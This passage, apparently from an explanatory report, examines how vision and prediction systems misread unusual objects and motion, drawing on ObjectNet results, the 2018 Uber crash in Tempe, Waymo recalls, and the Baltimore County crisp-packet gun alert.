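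Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, were tested on the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures of those objects. For one of them, ResNet-152, accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and viewpoints. These differences between conditions are probably somewhat overestimated, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, which lets chance variation widen the gap between best and worst.

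The unfamiliar look of amateur phone pictures does not seem to explain the drop. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures raised its accuracy from 29% to 39% with eight examples of each object, and to only 50% with 64. On other photo collections, eight examples typically add about 37 points. In a preliminary test, people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the pictures show several objects while only one label counts as correct. He drew a box around the intended object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared kinds and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures. One classifier recognised 70% of the bananas in the boxes, but only 27% in the whole pictures. But his scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, so his results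 recovered only 10 to 15 points of the original drop in accuracy. Even if boxes added 30 points to the best published score, a gap of at least 15 would remain. He also found wrong labels in the collection, and objects that people can barely recognise. The original drop therefore came from both real recognition failures and uncertainty about which object to name.

By 2025 the largest models had closed this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives results for three sizes of a model that picks the closest match to a picture from a list of written names. The table shows the percentage of pictures labelled correctly.

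| Size of the image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared kinds | ObjectNet, all 313 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion parameters | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| 0.3 billion | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| 0.1 billion | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |

The ImageNet column covers 1,000 kinds of object, so the first two columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, ResNet-152 got 29% on the shared kinds, and the 40-point drop has clearly disappeared. The top score is atypical of large models, since five others in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) scored between 73.0% and 82.2%. The smallest model in the table, the kind a robot with a modest onboard computer might run, loses much more accuracy than the largest when objects are in unusual positions.

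These models trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, many times more than ImageNet contains. They may have learned something general about how rotated objects look, or their training data may have included so many upside-down chairs that the pose is no longer novel. An ObjectNet score alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### What a detector does with an unknown object

Unlike a closed-set classifier, a detector can report nothing. Annotators draw boxes in its training images only around objects on the list of known classes, and everything else counts as background. If wheelbarrows are not on the list, every wheelbarrow in the images trains the detector to ignore wheelbarrows. In use, the detector may treat an unknown object as background or assign it to a known class.

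The outcome depends partly on the formula for confidence. Many detectors, including YOLOv3, score each label separately with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). A score of 4 gives 98%, and −6 gives 0.2%. The unknown object that got 94% confidence for "person" with softmax falls below any sensible threshold here, so the detector doesn't report it. Other detectors use softmax but add "background" to the list of labels, which has a similar effect if the background score is high enough. With either kind, an object has to resemble a known class to get a confident wrong label. For example, a sofa that scores 3 for "car" gets 95% from the logistic function.

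If the detector overlooks the sofa, a camera-only robot may drive into it. If the detector labels it "car", the robot may stop in time but then wait for the sofa to move. Robots face the same risks with known objects in odd poses. Alcorn and colleagues found that YOLOv3 also misclassified 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong, across the 13 objects that both models had labels for.

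*Open-set detection* adds "unknown object" to the possible outputs. A common design separately estimates whether a region contains any object, and reports an unknown when that estimate is high but the evidence for every listed label, which can be measured by energy, is weak. The object estimate is the weak point because the detector learned it from listed objects too. It may miss objects with very unfamiliar shapes or mistake a sharp-edged shadow for an object.

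A warning about an unknown object two metres wide is often enough to stop a slow robot. A car at speed needs more than the label "unknown". Alcorn and colleagues argue that it has to estimate at least some of the object's properties to limit the damage.

*Open-vocabulary detection* replaces the fixed list with words in a prompt. One network turns each region of the image into a list of numbers (a *vector*), and another does the same for the words. The two networks train together on captioned pictures so that matching images and words get similar vectors. The detector labels each region with the words whose vector is most similar to the region's. An operator can add "sofa" or "kangaroo" to the prompt without retraining the networks.

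The prompt is still a list, though. If it contains only "person", "car" and "dog", the detector still has no correct label for the kangaroo. Long prompts cause other errors because they contain more names that nearly fit. The largest Perception Encoder model's score drops from 88.2% to 79.0% when ObjectNet grows from 113 kinds of object to 313, although the added objects may also be harder to recognise. With a general prompt such as "object on the street", nobody has to foresee the sofa, but the detector may still miss it, as Grounding DINO's misses in the street-scene test showed.

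### Have vision-language models solved the problem?

Large vision-language models can answer in any words, so they don't need a list of permitted names. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested several on ImageNet pictures with and without such a list. Without it, GPT-4o named 70.9% of the objects correctly, or 77.6% when scored against corrected labels. The list raised both scores by about 4 points. LLaVA-OV, a model that anyone can download, did better without the list, scoring 62.0% on the original labels compared with 43.4% with it. About half of this difference arose because the model, when given the list, gave answers that were not on it, which a closed-set classifier cannot do.

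The most favourable evidence on unusual poses comes from Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and rotated, and offered two possible names for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
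| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had unlimited time and took about two seconds on average. The other models scored low partly because of how the images were chosen. Almost half of the rotated images were included because EfficientNet, another vision network, had mislabelled them, and networks tend to share errors. On the remaining rotated images, the best vision-only network got 82% and people got nearly 100%. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses, so the 97% failure rate from 2018 was already out of date.

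Choosing between two names is much easier than a robot's usual task, because the correct name is always one of the options and the viewer can check each against the picture. A robot in a cluttered kitchen has no such shortlist, and it first has to notice that an object is there. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) asked models to list what a picture contained. With one prompting method, 97.5% of the objects GPT-4o listed were present, but it missed about a quarter of those it should have found. Another method cut omissions to about 12%, but the share of listed objects that were present fell to 89%. As is usual in detection, reducing false negatives increased false positives, and here the wording of the prompt set the balance between them. Omissions were still common with the newer GPT-5 in the ORIC test.

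These models can give fluent, detailed descriptions that are wrong. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), researchers rotated a photograph of a herder with horses and showed it to Gemma-3. The model described the upright picture correctly. When the picture was upside down, the model described a man hanging over water with a semicircle of ducks, and at 270 degrees it described a grieving man beside a sheep pen. One photograph can't show how often such errors occur, but descriptions like these would give a robot's planner no obvious grounds for rejecting them.

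Two papers test how well models handle rotation and changes of viewpoint. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine downloadable models detected that an object had turned in 84.2% of cases. On two tasks that required judging how far it had turned, they scored 37% and 39%, compared with 33% for guessing and 93% and 89% for people. Commercial models did better overall but showed the same pattern. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could match a scene with another picture of it. GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the viewpoint stayed the same, but was right 31% of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more, where guessing gives 25%. When the wrong answers were easier to rule out, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose to 55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%.

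The strongest current models do better on related tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) includes a test of 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, folding and three-dimensional views. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of a set designed to be out of distribution. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%.

These 2026 tests are indirect evidence, because none of them requires a model to name a strange object. They suggest that many models recognise upside-down chairs mainly because their training data contains many chairs, which would help less with an object that is rare in any position. The best large models are close to human accuracy on common household objects in almost any pose, provided the object is alone and clearly visible. The claim that the problem is solved is much weaker for crowded scenes, small onboard models and objects that hardly appear in the training data. A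 vision-language model can at least answer "I don't know", unless its training has led it to guess.

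## Why is unusual motion misread?

A self-driving car has to identify an object and predict where it will be in a few seconds. Motion-prediction software usually combines the object's movement so far with an assumption about how things of its kind behave. The prediction can be wrong if the software loses the record of past movement, if the object is mislabeled, or if it is labeled correctly but doesn't move as its kind normally does.

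### Why a tracker needs history

A tracker needs several linked detections to estimate a velocity, and the estimate improves as they accumulate. Suppose each position has a random error of 10 centimetres and a new one arrives every tenth of a second. The typical error of a velocity estimated from only two detections is √2 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.4 metres a second, which is as fast as a person walks. If the tracker fits a straight line through *N* detections, the typical error is

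*σ*ᵥ = (*σ*/Δ*t*) √(12 / (*N*(*N*² − 1))),

where *σ* is the position error and Δ*t* the time between detections. Five detections bring the error down to 0.32 metres a second and ten bring it down to 0.11. About a second of history is therefore enough to show that someone is walking, but a tenth of a second is not.

Suppose a woman is 5 metres to the side of a car's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second. She will reach the lane in 5/1.4 = 3.6 seconds. Two trackers measure her position perfectly, but only one keeps her history. The other resets its estimate of her velocity to zero whenever her label changes, which in this example happens several times a second.

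| Time since first detection | Distance from the lane | Predicted arrival, history kept | Predicted arrival, velocity reset to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.6 m | in 2.6 seconds | never |
| 2 seconds | 2.2 m | in 1.6 seconds | never |
| 3 seconds | 0.8 m | in 0.6 seconds | never |
| 3.6 seconds | 0 m | now | already there |

A car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres a second) needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The tracker that keeps her history can warn the car after one second, with more than 50 metres to spare. The other tracker gives no warning until she crosses the edge of the lane. If the side of the car is a metre inside that edge, she will be in front of the car 0.7 seconds later, after it has travelled another 14 metres.

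### What a label implies about movement

A test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had this fault. In March 2018 it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's software, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software made forecasts. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The label and the object's place on the road determined its *goal*, which was what the software assumed the object was trying to do. The software then generated several possible paths from the goal and the tracking history.

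| Label | Assumed goal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Follow the traffic in that lane | Along the lane |
| Bicycle in a traffic lane | Follow the traffic in that lane | Along the lane |
| Pedestrian away from a crossing | None | Possibly across the road, if the label stayed the same long enough to give a velocity |
| Other | None | Stays where it is |

The software treated an object labelled "other" as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

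Under these rules, even if the software locates a person in the next lane precisely, labeling her a vehicle makes it predict that she will travel along that lane and never enter the car's. The software also chooses goals from a fixed list, as it does labels, so it assigns a wrong goal or none to an object doing something that isn't on the list.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, away from any crossing. Uber's car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself and approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

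| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Radar detected her and estimated a speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | Lidar detected her as a new object, with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The label had stayed the same, so history was available |
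| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between static and along the left lane | History lost at every switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | History available again |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
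| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

When the sensors detected her at 5.6 seconds, the car was about 107 metres away, more than three times the distance it needed to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. For more than four seconds after that, the software had her position but did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

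The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of history, respectively, under an unchanged label, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. If the position errors were similar to those in the example above, that history was too short to show reliably that she was walking sideways, so the software based its forecast on the assumed goal.

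Because the software treated her as static, it planned at 1.5 seconds to pass to her right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that was no longer possible.

NTSB investigators write that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing and the design made no provision for jaywalkers. But by their own account, the software could recognise pedestrians and, if the label stayed the same, could predict that one would cross mid-road. The missing provision explains why the software didn't assign a pedestrian there the goal of crossing, but it's less clear how it would have caused the wrong label.

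People often cross roads away from crossings, even though this software had no goal for it. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people doing this, and their training covered it. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

### Why the car did not brake

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected one, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but got no alert when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make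 it less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But a limit on how fast braking could build up meant it took more than a second to reach full force, so even without the delay the car would still have been going at over 30 mph. The forecasts had been wrong for so long that most of the chance to help her had passed by the time the software recognised the emergency.

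The car's human operator could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, and gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

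Uber also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the car was in self-driving mode, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

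After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for jaywalking. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it would only soften a collision. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and reported to the NTSB that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. Because the new version contained other changes, the test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

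### A pickup truck towed backwards

A robot can track an object for a long time and label it correctly, yet still predict its path wrongly if the object doesn't move the way its type usually does. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup hung out at an angle, partly in the taxi's lane to the right. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, states that the front left of the taxi hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

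According to the filing, the software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. The filing gives no technical cause and mentions no problem with detecting or labelling the pickup.

A plausible explanation is that the software predicted that vehicles would go where their wheels or bodies pointed. This usually works because tyres resist sliding sideways. A car angled at 20 degrees to its lane and moving at 10 metres a second would normally move sideways at 10 × sin 20° = 3.4 metres a second, leaving a 3.5-metre lane in about a second. The pickup kept its angle but stayed in the lane, so a predictor that assumed it would move clear could have forecast a gap that did not open.

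Learned predictors avoid hand-written rules of this kind, but they also have trouble with rare motion, because their training usually minimises an average error. In an invented example, a predictor is wrong by half a metre for ordinary vehicles and by 5 metres for vehicles towed at an angle, and one vehicle in 10,000 is towed that way. Reducing the error for towed vehicles to half a metre would improve the average by less than half a millimetre. Ordinary training therefore does little to correct the rare case, and an average test score would barely reveal it. Engineers can give rare examples more weight or simulate them, but they have to think of them first. People can also make odd movements on purpose, as US Marines did when they somersaulted towards a robot that was meant to detect them.

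Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. An update can also introduce new prediction errors, as one did in 2025.

### Misjudged intentions

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. An older feature moved the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault and linked 12 traffic citations to it.

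Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars that November. A year later the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The fix may have been incomplete, or the later violations may have had other causes.

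A rolling roadblock is harder to interpret, because the movement makes little sense without its purpose. A police car weaves slowly across every lane of a motorway with its lights on so that nobody behind can pass, which opens a gap in the traffic for crews to clear debris or deal with an accident. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock in California in autumn 2026 and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

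The journalist Mack Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first rolling roadblock confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind it anyway, because a police officer swerving with lights on probably doesn't want to be overtaken. Software that plans only a few seconds ahead may instead treat one side of the road as open each time the police car swings to the other. Neither journalist reports what Waymo's software predicted, so this explanation is a guess.

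In another fault, which resembles the lost history in Tempe, a car lost track of an instruction. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Then crossing traffic hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo's analysis found the system did not fully retain the instruction while the officer was out of view. A tracker carries forward a hidden person's position and velocity but not an instruction, so the software has to store the instruction separately, along with a rule for when it ends. Waymo finished installing an update for this fault in November 2026.

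Some other recent recalls concern misjudged situations rather than unusual movement. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did not recognise the zone. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 such incidents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in the car's response rather than its perception, in which a car might detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down without stopping.

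Some collisions with fast-moving people involve no misreading. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1 reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Federal investigators were still examining the collision in November 2026. When a person suddenly emerges from behind an obstacle like this, any tracker has almost no earlier motion to use.

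### Why these incidents give no error rate

Calculating how often a car misreads towed vehicles requires knowing how many it met. Waymo called the configuration of December 2023 "exceptionally rare" but gave no number. The company told IBTimes UK in 2026 that it provides over half a million trips a week (*Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*), but few of those can include a truck towed at an angle. The same problem applies to the school buses. Twelve violations would be an error rate of 1.2% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, and 0.012% if they had met 100,000.

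The number of errors is uncertain too. A forecast can be badly wrong without anyone noticing if the object stays out of the way. People also count different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to one software fault, while Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin alone. NHTSA told Waymo in its opening letter that the investigation had begun with a media report of one incident.

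The size of a recall does not show how common a fault is. The two recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488 cars because that appears to be the entire fleet, as Rivers notes. The recall over closed motorway lanes followed 11 incidents.

Because the cars share software, their errors are also not independent. The two collisions with the pickup count as two events, but the second taxi had the same software fault as the first and met the same truck minutes later. Two human drivers might well have reacted differently. If most of the fleet would have made the same mistake, the number of collisions depends mainly on how many cars happened to come up behind that truck. A collision rate measured before a software update also may no longer apply after it.

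The incidents can't show whether these cars misread odd movement more often than people do, either, without figures for human drivers in the same situations. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing does not give the rates. The company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which Rivers cites, covers driving as a whole, and most driving involves no unusual movement.

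## When is a harmless object treated as a threat?

Uber accepted a one-second delay in emergency braking to avoid false alarms. Designers can instead let a system respond to weak evidence and accept more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The alarm rule

Suppose a system estimates that an object is a threat with probability *p*. Responding to a harmless object costs C_false, and ignoring a real threat costs C_miss. The expected cost of responding is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_miss. Responding is therefore cheaper when

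*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should treat an object as a threat whenever the chance that it is one exceeds 1%. An object that is 98% likely to be harmless has a 2% chance of being a threat, so the system responds to it. If it responds to 50 such objects, on average 49 of those responses will be false alarms, even though its probabilities are accurate and it follows the rule exactly.

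The formula holds only if a response prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the benefit of responding is halved, so the threshold rises to about 2%.

The harm done by a false alarm also depends on the response. Suppose that asking someone to look at a picture does 1 unit of harm, sending armed police to an innocent person does 10,000, and missing a gun does 990,000. Asking someone to look is then justified when the probability of a gun is above about one in a million, while sending police is justified only when it is above 1%. A school can therefore sensibly review thousands of pictures that would not justify a call to the police.

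A detector's confidence score is often a poor substitute for *p*. As the umbrella calculation showed, the score has to be corrected for how rare guns are where the camera is installed.

### What rarity does to an alarm

If a detector sees harmless objects 100,000 times a day and raises an alarm for 0.01% of those sightings, it produces 10 false alarms a day, or about 36,500 in ten years. If a real weapon appears once in those ten years and the detector catches it, only about one alarm in 36,500 is real.

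The example can be extended by adding a person who checks every alarm. This person wrongly confirms the alarm for one in 1,000 harmless pictures and recognises a real weapon 95% of the time. These figures are also invented.

| Stage | Harmless objects in ten years | Real weapons, on average | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 365 million | 1 | 0.0000003% |
| Alarms from the detector | 36,500 | 1 | 0.003% |
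| Alarms the person approves | 36.5 | 0.95 | 2.5% |

With the costs above, a raw alarm justifies having a person look, but its probability of being a real threat is far below the 1% needed to send police. An alarm that the person approves passes that threshold. This calculation assumes the person's errors are largely independent of the detector's. If both make the same mistake with the same blurred picture, the second check adds much less.

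A false alarm can start at several points between the camera and the response:

- The label can be wrong, as when a detector takes a crisp packet for a pistol. Better pictures or more training may help.
- The label can be right but the system can lack context. A detector may correctly find a pistol that an actor is carrying in the school play, and more pictures of pistols will not correct that mistake.
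- The threshold can be low. If a detector fairly estimates a 2% chance that the packet is a pistol, and its designers chose to respond at 1%, the alarm is working as intended.
- The human check can fail, because the person makes the wrong decision or because the right decision does not reach whoever is about to act on the alarm.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The school district used Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The first entry and the dispatch time come from a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes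 UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flagged Allen with 90% confidence, and Omnilert's own reviewers approved the alert |
| 7:04 | The alert went out to the district and police |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison officer reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
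| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatched officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees and handcuffed them. They found no gun.

Headlines overstate how certain it is that the software mistook the packet for a gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, while Allen, who saw the picture, disagreed that it looked like a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded, in a report described by The Baltimore Banner, that the position and angle of Allen's hand caused the alert. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

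If the Inspector General is right, the software did use some of the surroundings, because a hand at the hip is evidence about what the hand holds. That evidence is weak, since people also hold phones and keys there. The software could not take into account the practice that had just ended or the lift the boys were expecting.

According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's reviewers approved the picture, but the district's reviewers recognised the object as a bag of crisps within two minutes. Omnilert describes its job as forwarding anything that could be a firearm, so its reviewers may have deliberately applied a low threshold. Police still came even though the district's reviewers had made the right decision.

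Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. According to the district, only its safety office decides whether to call police, and everyone else gets alerts for their information. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that message only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

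The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation. Whether she knew about the cancellation affects who is to blame, but in both accounts the alarm was badly designed, because cancelling an alert did not stop the people who had received it from acting on it.

The alert also began to sound more certain as people passed it on. Omnilert had sent a possible gun for review, but the first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had the image, unlike the planner in a staged robot, but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

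Omnilert's public reply changed over the following year. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, from October 2025, a spokesperson said the system had "operated as designed", because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review. After the lawsuit, the company apologised to the students and said that the incident should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The first reply is fair if the system is only the software and its reviewers, but much less convincing if it includes the 15 recipients. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, and have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text message.

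Allen's family believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, reasoning that it does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more errors with some skin tones or in some lighting. Counting false alerts by group would test for this, but it would not show whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which Allen's grandfather also asked.

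### How often do weapon detectors raise false alarms?

The term "false-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless sightings that trigger an alarm or the share of alarms that are false. In the invented example above, the same detector had a rate of 0.01% by the first definition and more than 99.99% by the second.

The public figures for Omnilert in Baltimore County concern the second quantity. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to notify police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats this as proof that more than 99% were false positives. That is probably close to the truth, but the figure doesn't prove it, because an alert about a security guard's own pistol, for instance, would be a correct detection that needs no call to police.

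Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If so, the software makes very few errors per image. The district says there are over 7,000 cameras, and the Inspector General says 9,500. With 7,000 cameras, each would raise a false alert about once every 19 months on average. If the software checked only one frame a second from each camera, it would examine about 600 million frames a day and raise one false alert for every 50 million. Almost all its alerts can still be false, because guns are so rare in schools.

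Baltimore City has installed scanners made by Evolv at the entrances of 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, school officials told a city committee that about 14,000 people pass through them each morning and that roughly 30% of entries trigger an alert. Nearly all the alerts are for objects such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

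That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 at each school every morning, and would come to about 750,000 over a 180-day school year. Each alert leads only to a bag search, so the inconvenience is small. But a scanner that picked 30% of pupils at random would also find 30% of the weapons, so Evolv's scanners have to flag a much larger share than that to justify their use. The school figures can't show whether they do, because almost no weapons came through.

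The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Evolv settled the case. If the allegation is true, changing the threshold alone can't reduce both kinds of error. The scanners would have to get better at telling weapons from harmless objects such as water bottles.

### A ship's gun and a cloud of chaff

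Reviewing an alert at Kenwood took two minutes. A warship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so some of its guns can fire without waiting for a person. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, one of these guns hit a friendly battleship.

The frigate USS *Jarrett* carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for shooting down missiles at close range. The battleship USS *Missouri*, which was bombarding Iraqi positions nearby, released chaff, thin metal strips that reflect radar to confuse incoming missiles. *Jarrett*'s gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. Several rounds struck *Missouri*, and one went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

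The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. It places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The ships were two to three miles apart, and *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit. The department's *TAB F* calls the burst an "accidental discharge" of four or five shells while ships were responding to a missile launched from the shore.

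The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms that day. A real Silkworm missile caused the first, at about 4:52 a.m., but *Jarrett*'s gun did not fire because the missile was out of range. The second came in the afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left. Another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a probable missile. *Missouri* released chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and *Jarrett*'s gun locked on to it and fired.

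The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the Navy's own history of the frigate, describes the morning attack in detail, including the missile's speed of 605 knots, but it doesn't mention the afternoon alarm or the burst, so it doesn't settle the matter.

The War Zone's version of the sequence is probably more reliable, because it explains why *Jarrett*'s gun didn't fire in the morning and which ships were present later. The Department of Defense's investigators were looking for people who might have been exposed to depleted uranium from ammunition, so the hour of the burst mattered little to them, and they could easily have merged two alarms from one day. But theirs is the official account, and the video The War Zone describes can't show what *Jarrett*'s gun was doing, because it was filmed inside *Missouri*'s gun-control room.

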